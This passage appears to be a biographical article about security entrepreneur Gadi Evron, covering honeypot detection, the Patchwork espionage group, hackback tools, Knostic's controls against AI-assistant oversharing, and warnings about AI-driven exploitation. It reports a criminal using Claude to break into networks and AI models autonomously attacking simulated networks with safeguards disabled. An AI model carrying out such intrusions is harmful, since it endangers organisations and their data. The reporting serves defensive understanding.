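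*Low Interaction Honeypots Revisited* (Watson, 2015) described the choice between two kinds of honeypot. Watson was writing for the Honeynet Project, a volunteer group that had developed honeypots since 1999. A "high interaction" honeypot is a complete computer that collects the best information, but an intruder can take it over and use it to attack others. A "low interaction" honeypot only imitates a service, such as a login prompt. It is cheap and fairly safe, and it works well against worms and automated scans, but it will not occupy a skilled attacker for long.

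An attacker who recognises a decoy can avoid it or use it to mislead the defender. Evron, Dean Sysman and Itamar Sher discussed this weakness in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August 2015. Evron gave examples in a preview, Dark Reading's *Breaking Honeypots For Fun And Profit* (2015). One well-known honeypot always sent visitors the same greeting. Another could be identified by its reply to a specially made packet, and a third because it blocked visitors after a certain number of connections. According to the abstract, Black Hat's *Breaking Honeypots for Fun and Profit* (2015), the speakers looked for gaps in each honeypot's imitation of a network protocol or operating system, and for flaws in its code. They also scanned the internet for honeypots. Evron reported that Iran and a major cloud provider used the same tools, which he took as a sign of how old the technology was.

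The SANS Internet Storm Center recommended the talk to anyone deploying low-interaction honeypots. The weakness was already well known. Watson, writing the week of the conference, traced attempts to detect honeypots back to 2003 articles in the hacker magazine Phrack. He also recalled a 2004 Black Hat talk in which German students showed how to detect and defeat Sebek, a hidden component of the Honeynet Project's high-interaction honeypots.

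The Sebek case complicates Cymmetria's argument that decoys should be real machines. A real machine avoids the flaws of an imitation, but its monitoring software or an apparent lack of users can still reveal that it is a decoy. The Black Hat talk covered existing honeypots, so it is not evidence that MazeRunner's decoys were harder to spot. Cymmetria did have one advantage even against a suspicious intruder, who would lose time questioning every password he found.

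### Patchwork

The best public evidence that Cymmetria's method worked is its investigation of a group it called Patchwork, published on 7 July 2016. In the attack it studied, which took place that May, the group emailed selected people a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw Microsoft had patched in 2014. The attackers then copied many documents from victims' computers.

Ullrich said Cymmetria's decoys for the intruders included a shared folder and a server that offered remote desktop access, which lets a user operate a computer from elsewhere. Cymmetria also left documents that pointed to the server. After about three days, the intruders found the folder and tried to open it. They then connected to the server but could not log in, because the documents did not contain the password. Cymmetria had left it in the infected computer's memory, and they would have needed a tool such as Mimikatz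 to extract it.

The failed login revealed the attackers but gave the defenders no new malware to examine. Evron told Kerner that Cymmetria had also built a more complicated decoy to capture the group's second-stage malware. The attackers installed this malware only on computers with valuable data, according to Softpedia's *Despite low-level malware writing skills, Patchwork APT infected over 2,500 victims* (2016).

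The attackers copied almost all of their toolkit from GitHub and hacking forums, including the free testing tools Meterpreter and PowerSploit, so Cymmetria named the group Patchwork. The first program posed as "Baidu Software Update", after the Chinese search company, and looked for the Chinese antivirus program 360 Total Security. The second stage used the name "Net Monitor". MITRE ATT&CK's *Patchwork* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, has further details.

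Ullrich thought three days was a good result, since victims of such attacks usually take months to notice them, but by then the intruders already had the documents from the first computer. It is also unclear whether MazeRunner discovered the group. Softpedia reported that Cymmetria's product was the first to catch it, while Ullrich described an operation that Cymmetria had started in order to learn more about a particular attacker. The decoy for this group's "specific" malware suggests that Cymmetria already knew something about it. The case is good evidence that real intruders follow a planted trail, but weaker evidence that MazeRunner would have found them unaided. It also did not test the decoys against experts, as these intruders failed to get a password out of memory.

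IBM has since had a similar result. Its analysts watched a group they call ITG27 operate in two fake networks, one imitating a company specialising in electric grids and the other a state-level government agency. According to IBM, the intruders installed a previously unknown backdoor in the first and stole fake documents from the second.

Softpedia reported Cymmetria's count of Patchwork's victims as at least 2,500 machines since December 2015, while Kerner wrote of 2,500 organisations and government agencies. The figure more likely refers to machines, since one organisation can have many infected computers. Most targets were governments and related organisations working on Southeast Asia and the South China Sea. Evron called the group's success "quite mind-boggling" given its low technical ability.

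Cymmetria was cautious about saying who was responsible. Many of the main targets were in countries neighbouring India, and others worked on issues that affected it. Cymmetria wrote that this "correlates with intelligence requirements necessary for a pro-Indian entity", but called the link circumstantial. The hours at which the attackers edited their malware and ran their servers also fitted India, but the company warned that someone could have planted such evidence.

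Evron's profile now reads "Patchwork (India)", but other sources still disagree about who is behind the group. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of military personnel and activists in Southeast Asia* (2023) calls it Indian and state-sponsored, while MITRE's entry, last updated in October 2025, says it has not been definitively attributed. The profile also says Evron exposed Patchwork for the first time. That may be true of this campaign, but MITRE reports that the same people are believed to have been behind Operation Hangover, an earlier campaign.

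The group continued its attacks after it was exposed. The security company Symantec later found it targeting energy, aviation and financial companies, among others, with almost half of the targets in the United States, according to Security Affairs' *Patchwork hacker crew is spying on companies in multiple industries*.

### Art into Science

In January 2016 Evron founded A Conference for Defence (ACoD), also known as Art into Science, and he directed it until July 2023. Its aim, according to his profile, was "taking the attacker off the pedestal", whereas security conferences often celebrate new ways of breaking things, as his own Black Hat talk had the previous summer. Defenders were meant to present models and methods that others could repeat in their own organisations, so that defence would depend less on individual talent. SANS, a security training organisation, also credits him with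 establishing and chairing the conference. Its success depends on whether defenders adopted the methods presented there, but the profile gives no examples.

Cymmetria's free edition of MazeRunner was a more concrete attempt at sharing methods. A version released in March 2017 let users exchange descriptions of attackers' tools and techniques, which Evron compared to the detection rules shared by users of Snort, a free intrusion detection program. The edition had more than a thousand users by then, according to Dark Reading's *Cymmetria Releases MazeRunner Community Edition Update* (2017). Evron's profile puts the eventual number of users and contributors at over 3,000.

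### "Legal hackback"

In October 2017 Cymmetria released MazeHunter, a tool for acting against an intruder after an alarm. The company called this "legal hackback" and published a framework to help customers decide what they could legally do, according to Dark Reading's *New Tool Debuts for Hacking Back at Hackers in Your Network*.

Whether it was legal depended on which computer the customer acted against. The announcement *Cyber Deception Company Cymmetria Delivers Legal “Hack Back” Technology* (Jacob, 2017) described action on computers that the attacker controlled inside the victim's network. A company can normally investigate or wipe its own hijacked machines. In CTech's *Cybersecurity Firm Lets Clients Chase Hackers Back* (2017), Evron likewise said that Cymmetria did not pursue anyone beyond the customer's network. But the article also reported that the software could take over "the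 hacker's computer" and wipe its hard drive. If that meant a machine belonging to the hacker, the customer's legal position would be much weaker.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits private organisations from hacking back. Congress has twice declined to change this, according to Stener's *Delegating Hacking Back*. Supporters of a change argue that the police lack the resources to deal with the attacks. Opponents worry about diplomatic consequences and retaliation against the wrong party, which is a danger when attackers work through other people's computers, as they did in Estonia. Some of the dispute is over the term "hacking back", which, according to Lawfare, has come to include measures that victims take inside their own networks. In August 2026 President Trump ordered a programme in which vetted companies would work under government control to hack foreign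 criminal networks, but ComplexDiscovery reported that its legal basis was still unsettled.

### Funding, customers and sale

Evron founded Cymmetria with Dean Sysman, Ran Harel and Imri Goldberg. The company launched publicly in June 2015 with money from the investor Seedcamp (2015) and others, and spent that summer at Y Combinator, a Californian programme that funds and trains start-ups. The launch announcement, Dark Reading's *Cymmetria Launches* (2015), called it the first Israeli security company that Y Combinator had funded. It also mentioned several American installations and a partnership to design the product with one of the four biggest US banks, which it did not name. In November 2015 Sherpa Capital led a $9 million funding round, four months after a $1.5 million round.

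Those two rounds add up to $10.5 million. Globes' *Stage Fund buys Israeli cybersecurity co Cymmetria* (2019) gave the total as $10.6 million, while Evron's profile gives $12 million. Unannounced investment could explain the difference.

The profile also claims dozens of large customers, hundreds of thousands of protected computers and $2.4 million in total contract value. Total contract value covers the full life of each contract, so annual revenue may have been lower. The $2.4 million is about a fifth of the money Evron says he raised, and comes to $12 per computer if Cymmetria protected 200,000 of them. Cymmetria competed with other Israeli deception companies, including Illusive Networks and TrapX. It tried to stand out by offering a $1 million warranty to customers harmed by attacks that MazeRunner missed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cymmetria Offers $1M Warranty To Make Cybersecurity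 More Accountable*.

According to Evron's profile, the product detected eight state attackers, including Chinese, Indian and Iranian ones. The company description in Y Combinator's *Cymmetria* puts the number at five. The lower number may be older. Both come from the company or its founder, and neither source names the groups.

Stage Fund, an American private equity firm, bought Cymmetria in September 2019 on undisclosed terms. PrivSource's *Stage Fund Acquires Cymmetria* (2019) describes the buyer as a "turnaround and growth" firm, which, together with the small contract value, suggests but does not prove that Cymmetria was struggling and that the price was modest. Stage Fund's chief executive, Daniel Frydenlund, became Cymmetria's chairman, and the firm promised to strengthen development in Tel Aviv and expand sales from Denver. Evron told Globes that the team was "now poised for the long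 haul". According to his profile, he left that December. Startupim's *Cymmetria*, a start-up directory entry, now lists the company as inactive and closed because of the acquisition.

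## Knostic and the AI security community, 2020 to 2026

Evron joined Citi in May 2020, five months after he left Cymmetria, and worked partly on AI security. According to the profile that Stackforce copied, he headed the security team in the bank's AI centre of excellence. The team revised all of Citi's policies to cover adversarial AI, meaning attacks on AI systems themselves. For example, an attacker might corrupt a fraud detector's training data, or disguise a payment so that the detector misjudges it. The team also helped create a proof-of-concept attack. A bank's security policies are internal documents, so all of this rests on Evron's own description.

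In May 2022 he became CISO-in-residence at Team8, a venture group that builds and funds technology companies, and ran its CISO Village, a community of several hundred corporate security chiefs. ChatGPT appeared that November, and security chiefs soon came under pressure to let employees use it. Team8 published a guide for them on 18 April 2023. Evron introduced it in *A CISOs Guide* (2023), listing the questions they were asking, such as who in the company was using the technology and how to protect the information employees typed into it. According to the South China Morning Post, the guide rated the exposure of confidential data as a high risk, but manageable with proper safeguards.

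Evron's profile says that at Team8 he "wrote the now industry best practice on enterprise security and AI", which is his own assessment and presumably refers to this guide. Team8's press release, *New Report Supported by Hundreds of Security Leaders Uncovers Enterprise Risks*, describes the guide as the joint work of Team8 and the CISO Village. It lists Evron as one of the guide's authors and Michael Rogers, a retired US admiral and operating partner at Team8, as a contributor.

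When the war in Gaza began in October 2023, Evron and others set up the Israeli Cyber Coordination Center, or ILC4. Its volunteers gathered intelligence from public sources, responded to security incidents and supported the families of hostages. According to the profile, Evron led the group only until November, and it had over 2,000 volunteers, a figure that comes from him alone.

### An intern asks about layoffs

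Evron founded Knostic with Sounil Yu that same autumn. Evron became chief executive and Yu chief technology officer, Kovacs reported in *Knostic Emerges From Stealth With Enterprise Gen-AI Access Controls*. Yu had been chief security scientist at Bank of America. He also created the Cyber Defense Matrix, according to GMU NSI's biography *Sounil Yu*. The matrix is a grid with five kinds of asset (devices, applications, networks, data and users) on one side and five tasks (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) on the other. A company enters its security products in the grid and looks for empty squares.

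Evron wrote in *Knostic is RSA Conference Launch Pad Finalist* that he and Yu arrived at their idea while using models of this kind to think about AI in companies. Existing controls limit which files each person may open. Evron and Yu thought that a company with an AI assistant also had to control what each person may learn.

Their standard example was an intern who asks the company's AI assistant about expected layoffs and gets the same answer as the chief executive. An assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot or Glean searches the company's documents for relevant passages and passes them to a large language model (LLM), which writes the answer. It should search only the files that the person asking has permission to open. But if a personnel manager has saved the list of redundancies in a folder open to all staff, an intern who would once have had to know about the list and look for it can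 now just ask the assistant. In CTech's *Knostic raises $3.3 million for enterprise GenAI access control*, Evron gave the examples of a misfiled payroll spreadsheet and a presenter's comment left in a template.

The intern may learn about the layoffs even if every file is in its proper place. One document might announce a hiring freeze, another might end the lease on half an office, and a third might book meeting rooms for the personnel department all week. The intern is allowed to read all three, and a model that summarises them together can reveal the plan. Knostic's *Ending LLM Oversharing*, written by Evron in March 2025, reports a real case of this kind among the company's first nine customers, whose employees could work out the scope of a secret project from staff assignments and equipment purchases.

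Knostic's product handled misfiled documents and inference differently. It regularly asked the assistant test questions to find misfiled documents, according to SecurityWeek's *Knostic Secures $11 Million to Rein in Enterprise AI Data Leakage, Oversharing*. If a question asked as the intern brought up the redundancy list, an administrator could correct the folder's permissions. Correcting permissions could not prevent inference, because the intern had a right to see each of the documents, so Knostic changed the assistant's answer instead. The intern might be told that hiring had stopped, which everyone knew, but not the conclusion about layoffs. Yu contrasted this with ordinary access control, which can only allow or refuse access.

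To do either, the software has to determine what an intern needs to know. It inferred this from existing permissions and role descriptions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Knostic raises $11M to strengthen enterprise AI security with need-to-know access controls* (2025). A weakness of this method is that some existing permissions are wrong. If every intern can open the redundancy folder, the permissions imply that interns need it, and only the role description can show otherwise. Role descriptions also go out of date and rarely mention temporary work.

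A filter on the assistant's answers can remove too much or too little. An accountant lent to the personnel department for a month to calculate severance pay might get an answer with the essential numbers removed. That could be worse than a refusal, because she might not notice that anything was missing. An intern could ask a series of harmless questions and infer from the answers what the filter was meant to hide. The filter also does not stop anyone from opening the misfiled list directly, so the company still has to correct the permissions.

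How often the product made either mistake is unknown. Neither Knostic's funding announcements nor the press reports on them cite an independent test, and Evron's March 2025 post has no figures for leaks caught or answers wrongly withheld. Knostic won two start-up competitions in 2024, RSA Conference's Launch Pad and Black Hat's Startup Spotlight, but these prizes don't measure error rates.

### Investors and the turn to coding tools

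Knostic announced itself in April 2024 with $3.3 million from Shield Capital, Pitango First, DNX Ventures and Seedcamp, which had also backed Cymmetria. It had ten "design partners", companies that advise on a product during development, and two of its customers were running trials. Evron also reported more than $20 million in potential sales. Kovacs's article included praise from Rogers, the Team8 partner and former director of the US National Security Agency who had contributed to the 2023 guide.

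In March 2025 Bright Pixel Capital led a further round of $11 million, which brought Knostic's total funding to $14.3 million. SiliconANGLE called it a Series A round, while SecurityWeek called it a seed round, which is an earlier stage. The new investors included Silicon Valley CISO Investments, whose members are security chiefs and so potential customers. In April Knostic announced another $5 million when it became a finalist in the RSA Conference's Innovation Sandbox contest.

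In CTech's *AI security startup Knostic raises $11M to stop corporate leaks*, Evron said that businesses could not adopt AI assistants without Knostic. He contradicted this about a year later on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, complaining that companies were adopting AI "like crazy" without waiting for security. He also called Microsoft's Office assistant "mostly a failure for now", although Knostic had built its first product largely around it. By contrast, he said, OpenClaw, an AI agent with very poor security, had gained 1.5 million users within a day or two.

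By then Knostic had changed direction. Until the summer of 2025 most of its articles were about oversharing and access control. From that autumn they were increasingly about coding assistants and AI agents, and Evron's 2026 biography for the ISSA LA Security Summit calls Knostic "an AI agent security company". Agents pose a different danger because they can run commands, change files and use their owners' passwords, and someone who takes control of an agent can do the same. Weak demand for Copilot would be a good reason for the change, though Evron has not given it as the reason.

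On the podcast, Evron named his favourite attack, a malicious extension that someone downloads into a code editor without noticing the harm. Extensions are small add-ons that can usually reach whatever the programmer can, including source code and access keys. He admitted that editors had this weakness before AI, but thought the people using them had changed. People in sales and finance now write programs by describing what they want in English, and nobody has trained them to judge the software they install.

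A few months later Knostic tracked such an attack, which it named SaassyCode. On 1 June 2026 it reported two malicious extensions for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. Their names, ManageRBLX and TrelloBlox, suggest the attackers were targeting people who make games for Roblox. A week later, "Update and Infect" put the count at nineteen. On 11 June Knostic reported five more, which had appeared after it made the campaign public, and put total installs at over 32,000. Four repackaged versions with a new way of delivering the malware followed in August, bringing the total to 28 extensions in less than three months. The number of victims is less certain, since one person can install an extension several times or on several computers. The attackers' quick return recalls the botnet operators of 2006, who replaced their servers as fast as Evron's volunteers could report them.

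### Prompt||GTFO and [un]prompted

In these years Evron first organised online meetings called Prompt||GTFO, where speakers had five minutes, preferably without slides, to show what did or didn't work for them when they used AI in security. He told the podcast that the speakers included Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, and the reverse engineer Halvar Flake. When he saw that there was an audience of working specialists, he decided to hold a conference and "take AI back from the marketers".

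Evron planned [un]prompted for 120 people, or 200 at most. The waiting list reached 200, the organisers moved to a larger venue, and the list filled up again. They received almost 500 proposals, about 40 per cent of them in the last three days. The conference opened in San Francisco on 3 March 2026, according to Infosec Conferences' *[un]prompted*. It had 55 talks on two stages over two days, according to Conference Intel's *[un]prompted 2026*. Evron complained in his opening remarks that research conferences do little to bring people together informally.

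[un]prompted's *Call for Speakers* (2025) described the event as "vendor-agnostic", though the head of a security vendor chaired it. The event was much more open than the vetted mailing lists where Evron had become known. Anyone could propose a talk, and [un]prompted published recordings of every session, including talks by Heather Adkins of Google and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. In April the organisers invited proposals for a second conference that October.

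### "Six months away, but hopefully longer"

Evron also became CISO-in-residence for AI at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in August 2025. On 27 August, he and Adkins published a warning on LinkedIn, *The AI Vulnerability Cataclysm is Coming* (Adkins and Evron, 2025). They wrote that they were "six months away, but hopefully longer" from a point at which AI might exploit software flaws too quickly for defenders to cope.

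Defenders have relied on attackers needing days or weeks to work out how to exploit a software flaw, which gives the software's owner time to install a fix. Adkins and Evron pointed to signs that AI was shortening this period. An AI system from the company XBOW was leading the rankings at HackerOne, where researchers report flaws for rewards, and teams in a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had found 54 flaws in four hours with tools that were now free to all. They conceded that older automated methods still beat many AI agents. Much of their advice was conventional, such as removing unused software, but they also recommended deceiving attackers, which had been the business of Evron's earlier company, Cymmetria.

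These examples showed that AI could find flaws, but there was much less evidence that it could carry out whole attacks. In October they published a longer essay with the security writer Bruce Schneier, *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, 2025), which partly filled this gap. It cites a report by the AI company Anthropic about a criminal who had used its model Claude to break into networks, collect passwords, choose which data to steal and decide how much ransom to demand. The essay doesn't repeat the six-month estimate. It sketches how defenders might use the same technology, from faster research to networks that repair themselves, and describes all of this as speculation. One suggestion is "VulnOps", a permanent operation within a company to look for flaws in its software using AI.

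Six months later, "The AI Vulnerability Storm: Building a Mythos-Ready Security Program" recommended VulnOps and set a deadline for it. Evron was the lead author of the briefing, which is dated 12 April 2026. "Mythos" refers to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In tests that the UK's AI Security Institute reported that month, it became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

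The SANS Institute (2026), one of the publishers, announced that more than 60 people had contributed to the briefing and over 250 CISOs had reviewed it in a single weekend. Under its eleven priority actions, companies should start by using AI agents on their own code that same week and have VulnOps running within twelve months, according to Security MEA's *AI‑Found Zero‑Days Surge, Forcing Security Model Rethink*. A weekend is very little time to test such advice, so the number of reviewers is better evidence of concern than of the advice's quality. The briefing also reached people outside the industry. In May, a privacy board in San Diego attached it to recommendations on police surveillance technology to support a call for prompt patching (City of San Diego, 2026).

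By December 2026 the warning looked right about what AI could do but too pessimistic about how soon defences would fail. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help and by routes nobody had planted. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Real attacks were less impressive. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).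 These attacks were faster and cheaper than before, but they were easy to detect and exploited no new kinds of weakness, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The six months given in the LinkedIn post ended in late February 2026, and nothing the NCSC described amounts to a collapse of defence by then or since.

Defenders were also finding more flaws, as hoped in the October essay. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update and that Linux kernel developers had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But a fix protects only those who install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was.

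Evron had a commercial interest in the warnings, since Knostic sells protection against the risks they describe. Knostic promoted the April briefing on a page that also advertised its product for agents and coding assistants. Six weeks before the briefing advised companies to use AI to check their own code, Knostic had released OpenAnt, a tool for doing this, though it was free and open source. Evron also told the podcast that after a career spent avoiding "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt), he thought security people were now using too little of it, which is a reason to be wary of his timetable. Adkins and Schneier don't depend on Knostic's sales, though both contributed to the April briefing and Google also sells security products. The AI Security Institute and the NCSC are government bodies with nothing to sell, and their evidence comes from tests and reported incidents. After the December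 test, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).
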